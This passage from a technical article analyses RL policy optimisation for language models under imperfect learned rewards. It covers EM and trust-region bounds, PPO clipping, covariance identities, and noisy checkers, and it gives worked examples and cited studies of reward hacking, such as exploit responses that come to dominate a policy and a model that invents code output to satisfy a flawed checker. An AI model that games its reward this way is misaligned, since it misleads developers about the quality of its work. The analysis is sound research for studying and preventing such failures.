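Testing the surrogate is enough because the log-likelihood increases by at least as much as the surrogate does, which Ruth (2024) also proves in *A review of Monte Carlo-based versions of the EM algorithm*. But the confidence level applies to a single test, so a long run may still include some steps that lower the likelihood.

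The rule carries over to rewards. Using the minoriser of Ĵ that came from t ≥ 1 + log t, and m responses drawn from the old policy, the estimated gain is

Δĝ = (1/m) Σ_i r̂(y_i) · log [π_new(y_i) / π_old(y_i)].

A neural network can fit a small sample very closely, so the gain needs to be estimated on fresh responses, because the ones used for training would make it look too large. A developer could also skip the surrogate and compare the reward model's average scores on fresh responses from both policies. Both tests measure improvement in the learned value, and human labels would be needed to test the true value.

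### Negative weights

Xu's theorem covers an exact step with positive rewards. The practical algorithm in the same paper, EM Policy Gradient, changes the weights in three stages. It first standardises the rewards in each batch by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then passes the results through the sigmoid function σ, which maps them to between 0 and 1, and finally subtracts the batch mean of those values.

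Suppose a batch contains one vague, one correct and one confident wrong response, with learned scores of 1, 2 and 3. Standardising gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the sigmoid turns these into 0.227, 0.500 and 0.773. At this stage the weights are all positive, so Jensen's inequality still applies, but to the transformed scores, not r̂. Those scores are a poor measure of progress between batches, because their average stays near 0.5 however good the policy gets. Standardising also discards the size of the differences. Scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 would give almost the same three weights, even though gaps that small in a learned reward may be mostly noise.

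Subtracting the mean of 0.5 leaves weights of −0.273, 0 and 0.273. A negative weight reverses the inequality that the bound relies on, so the bound no longer holds and the surrogate can overestimate the gain.

The error has no upper limit. The algorithm maximises a weighted sum of log-probabilities, in which the vague response contributes −0.273 · log π(vague). This term is 1.26 when the probability is 0.01 and 6.29 when it is 10⁻¹⁰, and it grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. But the actual benefit of removing the response is finite, because its probability can't fall below zero.

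The surrogate can rise while the learned value falls. Suppose three responses have scores of 3, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Subtracting the average score of 1.5 gives weights of 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.35, 0.001 and 0.649, the surrogate rises by 0.43 because the middle response's probability drops almost to zero. But most of that probability goes to the worst response, so the learned value falls from 1.5 to 1.05.

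The usual KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a finite penalty can't offset an unlimited gain. Removing a response that had probability 0.4 under the reference policy and rescaling the others adds only −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Developers subtract a baseline to make the estimated gradient less noisy. Subtracting a constant that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the exact gradient at the current policy unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. A small enough step along that gradient raises the learned value, unless the gradient is zero. This improvement can fail with larger steps or many updates on the same batch. Ordinary policy gradients multiply each term by the ratio π_new / π_old, which shrinks as a response becomes rare and so weakens the push against it. EM Policy Gradient leaves out the ratio, so the push continues at nearly full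 strength.

The algorithm can still perform well. Xu reports a score of 0.742 on a set of difficult mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 0.730 for GRPO. The monotonicity theorem can't explain this result, and Xu says the theorem characterises the idealised procedure.

### Trust-region bounds

Another family of surrogates allows negative weights and compensates for them with an explicit penalty. These surrogates treat a response as a sequence of actions. Each action a selects the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected reward after choosing a minus the expected reward in state s under the current policy, so tokens that are worse than average have negative advantages.

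Schulman and colleagues introduced Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) in 2015. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, restate the bound behind it. With a learned reward it becomes

Ĵ_γ(π) ≥ Ĵ_γ(π_old) + [1 / (1 − γ)] · E[ (π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) · A(s, a) ] − [4ξγ / (1 − γ)²] · D_max².

Here Ĵ_γ is the learned value with each reward discounted by a factor γ for every token before it. E is the average over the states and tokens the old policy visits, with later states discounted. ξ is the largest absolute advantage, and D_max is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions in any state. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

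The right-hand side is a minoriser because the theorem makes it a lower bound on the objective and it equals the objective at π = π_old. At that point every ratio is 1, the average advantage is zero because advantages are measured from the policy's own average, and D_max is zero, so only Ĵ_γ(π_old) remains. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe repeatedly maximising the bound as a minorise-maximise algorithm.

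This surrogate also doesn't require the reward to have a meaningful zero. If rewards are undiscounted, adding a constant to every response's reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so no one has to choose an offset that makes the scores positive. The surrogate's weakness is the size of its penalty.

### Why the penalty explodes

A reward model usually scores a response once, at the end. With γ = 0.99, the score of a 4,096-token response would be discounted to about 10⁻¹⁸ of its value at the first token. Training therefore uses γ = 1. This makes the penalty coefficient infinite, because its denominator contains (1 − γ)². The coefficient is 39,600ξ at γ = 0.99 and about 4 million ξ at γ = 0.999.

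Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that TRPO's guarantee permits a trust region of radius (1 − γ) / 8γ. This radius is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and exactly zero at γ = 1, where the only permitted policy is the old one. They add that a useful positive radius may still exist, but that the discounted analysis can't establish one.

Qi and colleagues replace the discount with a fixed maximum length of T tokens. Their surrogate gain L is the average, under the old policy, of each response's reward times the sum of its tokens' relative changes in probability. They prove that

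Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_old) ≥ L − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D_max²,

where ξ is now the largest absolute reward.

A two-token response shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose only one response earns a reward of 1, and the old policy chooses each of its tokens with probability 0.5, so the value is 0.25. An update changes these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.41, relative changes of +20% and −18%. The surrogate gain is L = 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.005, but the new value is 0.60 × 0.41 = 0.246, a fall of 0.004. The surrogate adds the effects of the separate changes and leaves out their product. A response of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of positions whose changes can interact, so the penalty grows with the square of the length.

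When T = 4,096 and rewards are at most 1, the penalty is about 33.5 million times D_max². It stays below 0.01 only if the next-token distribution shifts by no more than about 0.0017 percentage points in every context.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter bounds on the gap between L and the true change in value, meaning the exact change in the average of whatever reward the developer supplies. In these bounds, δ is the largest KL divergence between the policies at any token, and K is the expected total KL divergence over a response. The table uses the paper's values of δ = 0.0001 and K = 0.01, with rewards between 0 and 1. The figures for 100 tokens apply the same formulas.

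| Bound on the error | Growth with length | T = 100 | T = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T(T − 1)δ | T² | 0.99 | 1,677 |
| (4/3) · T^1.5 · δ | T^1.5 | 0.13 | 35.0 |
| 2T · √(δK) | T, if K stays fixed | 0.20 | 8.2 |

Measuring total variation directly as well lowers the smallest error bound at 4,096 tokens to 4.1, far below 1,677. Li, Liu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee non-vacuous, but in their own example the bound is still four times the largest possible reward. A step passes the test only if L exceeds 4.1. Since the real gain can't exceed 1, a step could pass only if the surrogate greatly overestimated the gain. The linear growth also depends on keeping K small. If every token differed by the full 0.0001, K would be 0.41 and the last bound would be 52.

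Qi and colleagues also offer a linear alternative, L − 4ξD, where D is the expected total variation summed over the tokens of a response. They recommend it for long responses because it avoids the T² factor. The bound is valid but can never guarantee an improvement. L is at most 2ξD, because the average absolute relative change at each token is twice the total variation. L − 4ξD is therefore at most −2ξD, so the old policy always maximises it. The quadratic penalty is more useful in principle, because for a small enough step it shrinks faster than L.

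These are worst-case bounds, so a step that fails the test may still raise the learned value. The conditions are also hard to check because D_max and δ are maxima over all contexts, including ones that no sample contains. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a small average divergence does not limit the maximum. Their algorithm discards a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold, but the main guarantee still requires the divergence to stay within that threshold in every reachable context. A high acceptance rate is only evidence that it does.

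The surrogate can also fail to touch the objective at the policy being trained. Developers often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences give the two slightly different policies even when the parameters are identical. In models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, such a difference can change which subnetworks process a token and, in Li, Liu and colleagues' example, change the token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. The surrogate then touches the objective at the policy that generated the responses, which differs slightly from the one being trained. Qi and colleagues had a stable method that limited each update's distance from the generating policy, but performance collapsed when they measured the distance from the training program's recomputed version instead.

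### What clipping limits

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, replaces TRPO's constraint with a cheaper rule. Let ρ be the new probability of a sampled token divided by the old one. Each token contributes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside, and ε is often 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, the objective gives no reason to raise it further. GRPO uses the same clipping and estimates the advantage by comparing a response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

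PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so its objective never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. But the unclipped surrogate can overstate the gain, so PPO's objective isn't a lower bound on the learned value. In the two-token example, the ratios are 1.20 and 0.82 for the rewarded response and 0.80 and 1.18 for the alternative tokens. All four are within the permitted range, so clipping has no effect, and the surrogate rises even though the learned value falls.

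Clipping also doesn't limit total variation. That distance is half the average of |ρ − 1| over all possible tokens, whereas PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the token it sampled. In one example from Qi and colleagues, raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although the probability changes by only about one percentage point. In their other example, lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO allows, although the probability changes by 19 points. With a total variation of 0.19, the quadratic penalty for a 4,096-token response with rewards up to 1 is about 1.2 million.

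Clipping a token only removes the incentive to move its probability further. Tokens share parameters, so updates meant for other tokens can keep moving that probability.

Li, Tsu and colleagues construct a different form of clipping to enforce the trust region. Under standard assumptions, it produces the same update as a sample-based version of TRPO. The limit on each token depends on how much of a shared budget the other sampled tokens in the same state have already used. PPO and GRPO omit that dependence and use a hand-chosen limit. Keeping the budget that TRPO's guarantee prescribes wouldn't help, because that budget is zero at γ = 1.

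Limiting policy movement helps in experiments, whether or not the proofs apply. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should reach 100% accuracy on them. Training collapsed under methods with no trust region. Their method, DPPO, which blocks updates based on the estimated divergence between the two distributions, came close to 100%. They also traced the instability to updates that sharply reduced the probability of tokens in below-average responses. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, and blocking only those that cut a token's probability by 0.5 or more was enough to stabilise training.

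Cai and colleagues extend the trust-region theorem from total variation to a wide class of divergences. Their best version improved average scores by 50% on mathematics and 14% on coding over standard clipping. But their bound still has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so it doesn't explain those gains at γ = 1.

Like the EM theorem, the trust-region bounds apply to any bounded reward the developer supplies, accurate or not. Qi and colleagues also trained two language models against a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and DPPO raised the learned reward faster than GRPO did for both.

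## When one step also raises the true reward

The guarantees so far don't show whether the true value J rises along with the learned value Ĵ. For an exact reward-weighted update, a short calculation gives the change in J.

### The covariance identity

Take a single prompt and non-negative scores, and write E for the average over the old policy's responses. The update multiplies each response's probability by r̂(y) / E[r̂], so the true value afterwards is E[r · r̂] / E[r̂]. Subtracting the old true value, E[r], gives

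J_new − J_old = (E[r · r̂] − E[r] · E[r̂]) / E[r̂] = Cov(r, r̂) / Ĵ_old.

The covariance is positive when responses with above-average learned rewards tend to have above-average true rewards. Since Ĵ_old is positive, the change in the true value has the same sign as the covariance. Adding a constant to every score leaves the covariance unchanged, so it can't turn a rise in the true value into a fall, or a fall into a rise.

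In the running example, the correct response has a true reward r of 2, a learned reward r̂ of 2 and a probability of 0.5. The corresponding values are 1, 1 and 0.4 for the vague response, and 0, 3 and 0.1 for the confident wrong one. The average of r · r̂ is 2.40 and the product of the two averages is 1.4 × 1.7 = 2.38, so the covariance is 0.02. One update raises the average true reward by 0.02 / 1.7 ≈ 0.012, which is only about 5% of the 0.24 rise in the average learned reward.

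If the old policy instead had probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the same reward model error would give a covariance of −0.08, and an update would lower the true value from 1.35 to 1.31. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from simulated traffic, where a policy can earn a high proxy reward by stopping cars on on-ramps indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so a correlation measured on their driving doesn't reveal the problem.

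Splitting the learned reward into the true reward and an error, r̂ = r + e, shows which errors do damage:

Cov(r, r̂) = Var(r) + Cov(r, e).

If the error e is uncorrelated with true quality r, the sum Var(r) + Cov(r, e) equals Var(r), however large the error is. The step lowers the true reward only if the errors favour bad responses strongly enough for the negative covariance to outweigh Var(r). In the example, Var(r) is 0.44 and Cov(r, e) is −0.42, so the sum is 0.02.

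Exponential weighting has a matching identity. Let λ = 1/β be the strength of the weighting and π_λ(y) the policy proportional to π_old(y) · exp(λ r̂(y)). As λ grows, log π_λ(y) changes at the rate r̂(y) − E_λ[r̂], where E_λ is the average under π_λ. So

dJ(π_λ) / dλ = E_λ[ r · (r̂ − E_λ[r̂]) ] = Cov_λ(r, r̂).

At λ = 0 this is the same covariance as before, so a small enough exponential step raises the true value under the same condition. A larger step can overshoot because the covariance changes as λ grows. In the running example, weighting with β = 10 raises the true value from 1.4000 to 1.4005. With β = 1, which gives the RLHF optimum calculated earlier, the true value falls to 1.25 even though the starting covariance is positive.

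*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the identity to a distribution of inputs tilted towards high scores. When the score's covariance is positive with the proxy reward but zero or negative with the true reward, the proxy value rises while the true value stalls or falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which more optimisation lowers the true reward.

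### Imitating success

If the learned reward equals the true one, the covariance becomes a variance, so the step can't do harm. This is the case Russo analyses, in which training imitates successful attempts. For a single response, r(y) is the probability that y succeeds, and the relative gain from one exact update is

(J_new − J_old) / J_old = Var(r) / J_old² = χ²(π_new ‖ π_old).

The last term is the chi-squared divergence, χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y Q(y) · (P(y) / Q(y) − 1)². The second equality holds because the update multiplies each probability by r(y) / J_old. Russo calls the middle quantity action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success.

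The update also solves a trust-region problem. Among policies whose chi-squared divergence from the old policy is at most the action-influence, none raises the success rate more. The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to bound the gain by the product of how far the policy moves and how much the success probabilities vary. When a task takes several actions, the optimality result applies only to a first-order approximation of the gain, but the success rate from every state still rises by at least a fraction equal to the action-influence there.

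A limit on chi-squared divergence restricts changes to the policy more tightly than the same limit on KL divergence. With a chi-squared limit of 1, a response's probability can rise from one in a million to about 0.1%. With a limit of 1 on the KL divergence from the new policy to the old, it could rise to about 9.5%.

This caution can make progress very slow. In Russo's example, a policy chooses each of two arms half the time, and the arms succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. Imitating the successes changes the choice probabilities to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the possible improvement. But this failure is easy to notice because the policy has barely changed, and a developer can compute the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies without collecting new labels.

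With a learned reward, the same diagnostic measures only the gain in the learned value. In the running example, the divergence is 0.142, which matches the 14.2% rise in Ĵ, but the true value rises by less than 1%.

Russo also compares imitating success on a proxy with imitating true success. For a single response to a single prompt, the result is

(true gain using r̂) / (true gain using r) = √(Î / I) · Corr(r, r̂),

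where Î and I are the action-influence of the learned and true rewards. The running example has a ratio of 0.795 for the first factor and a correlation of 0.047. An update on the true reward would have raised J by 0.314, and the learned reward achieves 3.7% of that.

The first factor can exceed 1, so a proxy can beat the true reward if it separates responses more sharply. Russo illustrates this with 100 arms that a policy initially pulls equally often. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, with most outcomes near 0 or 1. The other has an average reward of 0.9, and its outcomes are reliably close to that. The proxy counts a pull as a success if its reward exceeds a threshold.

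Suppose the rewards of the 99 volatile arms each follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, in the middle of Russo's range. The average reward starts at 0.504, and an update on the reward itself raises it by 0.003. If success means a reward above 0.8, the good arm succeeds 92% of the time and the others 30%, so the update raises the average reward by 0.008. With a threshold of 0.99, the good arm succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the others 6.4%, so the update makes the volatile arms more likely to be chosen and lowers the average reward by 0.003.

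### A checker with fixed error rates

The identity becomes especially simple when responses are either correct or incorrect. Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability p, and an imperfect checker accepts or rejects each answer. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. Fitting the policy to the accepted answers gives a new accuracy of

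p_new = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

The covariance is p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR), so accuracy rises if and only if TPR exceeds FPR, provided p is not 0 or 1. Each update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by TPR / FPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, this factor is 4.5, and accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.66 after one update and 0.90 after two. Even a checker with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.4 raises accuracy, but only from 0.30 to 0.35 in one update.

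If the rates stay fixed, nothing stops this process short of perfect accuracy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same boundary for GRPO. In their simplified model, the share of wrong answers, w, changes at a rate proportional to

−(TPR − FPR) · [w(1 − w)]² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards. Training improves accuracy if TPR − FPR is positive, drifts if it is zero and collapses if it is negative.

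They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit-test verdicts. The table gives accuracy on separate problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
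| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Although both checkers had a difference of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The formula accounts for this through σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. For a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 with the checker that accepts no wrong answers and 0.44 with the other. GRPO divides by σ, so learning starts more than twice as fast with the first checker.

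It is less certain whether noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that it does without a KL penalty, but their runs were too short to confirm this. With a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on TPR − FPR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, although TPR − FPR was still 0.4.

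### Errors that training can select

If a frozen reward model overrates a response, it does so every time the policy produces that response, so its errors aren't random in this sense. Training then makes the response more common, which raises the error rate.

Suppose that 10% of a policy's wrong answers have a feature that always makes the checker accept them, and that the checker accepts 10% of the other wrong answers at random. The FPR is 0.19, slightly better than in the previous example. With a TPR of 0.9, the first update raises accuracy from 0.30 to 0.67. But it raises the share of wrong answers with the feature from 10% to 53%, so the FPR jumps to 0.57. The second update raises accuracy to 0.76 and the FPR to 0.93. The FPR is now above the TPR, so a third update would lower accuracy.

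Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on arithmetic problems, where they could check every answer exactly. In one experiment, the flawed checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. The false positive rate reached almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the covariance was close to zero and learning stalled. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right answer halved the accepted range and so lowered the initial false positive rate. The outcome was worse, though, because training now pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

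Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, almost all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. The policy could avoid the checker's error without giving wrong answers.

### Many prompts

A policy can shift probability between responses to a prompt, but it can't choose which prompts people send. With many prompts, and a policy that can adjust its responses to each one separately, the change in the true value is therefore

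J_new − J_old = average over prompts of Cov_x(r, r̂) / Ĵ(x),

where Cov_x is the covariance among the responses to prompt x. A correlation that pools responses to different prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two equally likely responses. The true rewards are 4 and 5 for the first prompt and 1 and 2 for the second, and the learned rewards are 5 and 4, then 2 and 1. Across all four responses the correlation is 0.8, because the reward model gives higher scores on the easier prompt. But it ranks the responses to both prompts the wrong way round, and an exact update lowers the average true reward from 3.00 to 2.89.

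The average true value can also rise while answers to some prompts get worse. If nine prompts gain 0.3 each and a tenth loses 0.5, the average rises by 0.22.

When the covariance is positive for some prompts and negative for others, the arbitrary per-prompt constants in a Bradley-Terry reward model can determine whether the update raises or lowers the true value. Suppose one prompt has a covariance of 0.5 and another has −0.3, and both have an average score of 1. The update raises the true value, averaged over the two prompts, by 0.10. Adding 9 to every score for the first prompt cuts that prompt's gain to a tenth, so the average true value falls by 0.125 instead.

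### Shared parameters

A neural network can't adjust every response separately. Suppose training can change only how often a model answers in plain text and how often in Python code. The model uses plain text 90% of the time, and 60% of those answers are right. Only 10% of its code answers are right, but the checker accepts all of them. Overall accuracy is 55%.

A policy free to adjust each response would improve to 0.86 accuracy, because the checker accepts every correct answer and rejects most wrong ones. The restricted policy can only shift towards code, the style with more accepted answers. Its use of code rises from 10% to 16%, and its accuracy falls to 0.52. The change in this policy's accuracy depends only on the covariance between the averages for the two styles, which is negative even though the covariance over individual responses is positive.

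Egashira and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind. Their checker accepted every correct answer and any wrong answer that contained a chosen word. Its TPR was therefore 1 and its FPR could not be higher, so the fixed-rate theory would rule out a collapse. Yet when the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a flawless checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. The model had learned to write Python-like code and invent the output. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to the start of otherwise sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

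To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues measured how often a phrase appeared before training and its conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it were. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative advantage tended to die out. These two measurements are closely related to the identity, because the covariance between true reward and a phrase's presence equals the phrase's frequency times the difference between the average true reward of answers containing it and the overall average.

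Gradient training departs from the identity even when each response has its own adjustable parameter. For a softmax policy of this kind, a small policy-gradient step on Ĵ changes J in proportion to

Σ_y π(y)² · (r(y) − J) · (r̂(y) − Ĵ).

This sum weights each response by π(y)², where the covariance uses π(y), so rare responses count for less in the sum. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 in the running example, the covariance is −0.08 but the sum is +0.03. A small gradient step would therefore raise the true value, while the exact reward-weighted update lowers it.

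Shared features add a further term. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work this out for a linear softmax policy, which gives each response y a vector of features φ(y). The response's logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability, changes at the rate

π(y) Â(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_{z≠y} π(z) Â(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where Â(y) = r̂(y) − Ĵ. The first term is the response's own contribution, and the second comes from every other response, in proportion to how similar its features are. A bad response that the reward model scores correctly can therefore still become more likely, if it resembles responses with high scores.

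### Accuracy, variance and speed

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs it puts in the right order. If it ranks all responses to a prompt correctly, the covariance for that prompt can't be negative. Less than perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because ranking accuracy ignores how large an error is. In one example, ten equally likely responses have true rewards from 1 to 10, and the reward model scores them all correctly except the worst, which it gives a 30. It ranks 80% of pairs correctly, but one update lowers the true value from 5.50 to 4.93.

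A perfectly accurate reward model also doesn't guarantee fast improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that policy-gradient training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The time it takes to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial variance in learned rewards. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the ranking.

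They trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models and used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement as the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models with variances of up to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, some of these less accurate models beat ArmoRM itself, which Russo's formula allows when a proxy separates responses more sharply. With longer training, the true reward from these models levelled off sooner and could decline.

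Across these runs, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, partly because the comparison included the deliberately squeezed model. A measure combining variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. High variance alone doesn't always predict a large gain in true reward. In a second set of experiments, the publicly available model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

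Some errors in the reward model speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.45, and a bad one has a reward of 0.1 and a probability of 0.50. An exact update on the true rewards raises J from 0.325 to 0.515. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a zero, J rises to 0.550, because the update leaves more probability for the best response.

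Shang and colleagues prove that the advantage can be arbitrarily large for gradient training. If the best response is rare enough at the start, a policy trained on the true reward first concentrates on the mediocre response and then takes a very long time to move away from it. Their proof assumes exact gradients and responses with no features in common. They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both.

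They also identify errors that usually make little difference, such as a wrong score that is still below the policy's average. Their harm-aware version of ranking accuracy therefore doesn't penalise a misranking when every dispreferred response scores below that average. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, this measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

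## What happens when the steps are repeated

Each exact update changes the policy, which changes the covariance between the learned and true rewards. That covariance determines whether the next update raises the true value, so with a frozen reward model, the first few updates can raise the true value and later ones can lower it.

### Four kinds of response

Suppose a policy can give four kinds of response to a prompt. The fourth is an exploit, a worthless response that the reward model scores highest.

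| | Bad | Fair | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The reward model looks excellent under the starting policy. Its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards, and it correctly ranks 99.8% of response pairs whose true rewards differ. The exploit makes up one response in a thousand, so it hardly affects either figure.

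After t exact reward-weighted updates the policy is

π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y) · r̂(y)^t.

The table follows the policy over 40 updates.

| Updates | Bad | Fair | Good | Exploit | Learned value | True value | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.360 | 0.349 | +0.1085 |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.416 | 0.442 | 0.003 | 0.578 | 0.650 | +0.0816 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.863 | 0.013 | 0.765 | 0.925 | +0.0134 |
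| 7 | 0.000 | 0.052 | 0.926 | 0.022 | 0.789 | 0.952 | +0.0028 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.939 | 0.028 | 0.796 | 0.955 | −0.0009 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0.861 | 0.696 | −0.0423 |
| 40 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0.026 | −0.0050 |

The learned value rises at every update, as the theorem guarantees, but the true value peaks after eight updates and then falls almost to zero. The covariance is still slightly positive after seven updates, so the eighth raises the true value, but it is then negative, so the ninth lowers it. A developer who sees only the learned value gets no warning of this, because it rises smoothly from 0.789 after the seventh update to 0.801 after the ninth.

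Early on, the policy improves by replacing bad responses with fair and good ones, and the reward model ranks those three correctly. Once the bad and fair responses are nearly gone, the main remaining difference in score is between good responses and exploits. Each update multiplies the odds of an exploit against a good response by 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25. The odds start at 1 to 199, so exploits outnumber good responses after 24 updates.

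Making the exploit rarer delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If the exploit's starting probability were one in a million, the true value would peak at 0.9996 after 18 updates, and exploits would overtake good responses after about 55. Reducing the starting probability a thousandfold delays that overtaking by only 31 updates.

Exponentiated scores have the same problem, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the exploit starts with a probability of 2%.

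People disagree about when such a run starts to count as reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true reward, bias and noise, and defines hacking as optimisation of the bias while the average true reward stalls or falls. In the example, that starts after the eighth update. *Correlated Proxies* counts a run as hacking only once the policy's true value falls below its level before training, which happens in the example at the 27th update, when the true value drops to 0.325.

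### The unhackability theorem

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) bears on whether an imperfect learned reward could be safe to optimise indefinitely. It calls two rewards hackable over a set of policies if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A reward that gives every policy the same value is trivially unhackable when paired with any other reward, since it never ranks one policy above another.

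*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that over the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank every pair of policies the same way. The same holds for any set of policies with an open subset, which roughly means that the set contains a policy that can be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The result therefore still applies when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

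For a single prompt, J and Ĵ are both linear in the response probabilities, so each has one fixed direction of fastest increase. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change to the probabilities raises Ĵ and lowers J.

For a single prompt, equivalence requires r̂ = a · r + b with a > 0, so even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can fail to meet this condition. Suppose bad, fair and good responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and learned rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that always gives the fair response has a learned value of 0.9 and a true value of 0.5. A policy that gives the good response 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time has a learned value and a true value of 0.6. The first policy therefore has the higher learned value but the lower true value.

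The theorem shows that a harmful change exists somewhere in the set of policies, but not that an algorithm will make that change or that the loss would be large. In the last example, repeated exact updates end at the good response and never lower the true value, because a correct ranking keeps the covariance from becoming negative. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts policies with a high true value and a low learned value, which training on the learned reward is unlikely to find.

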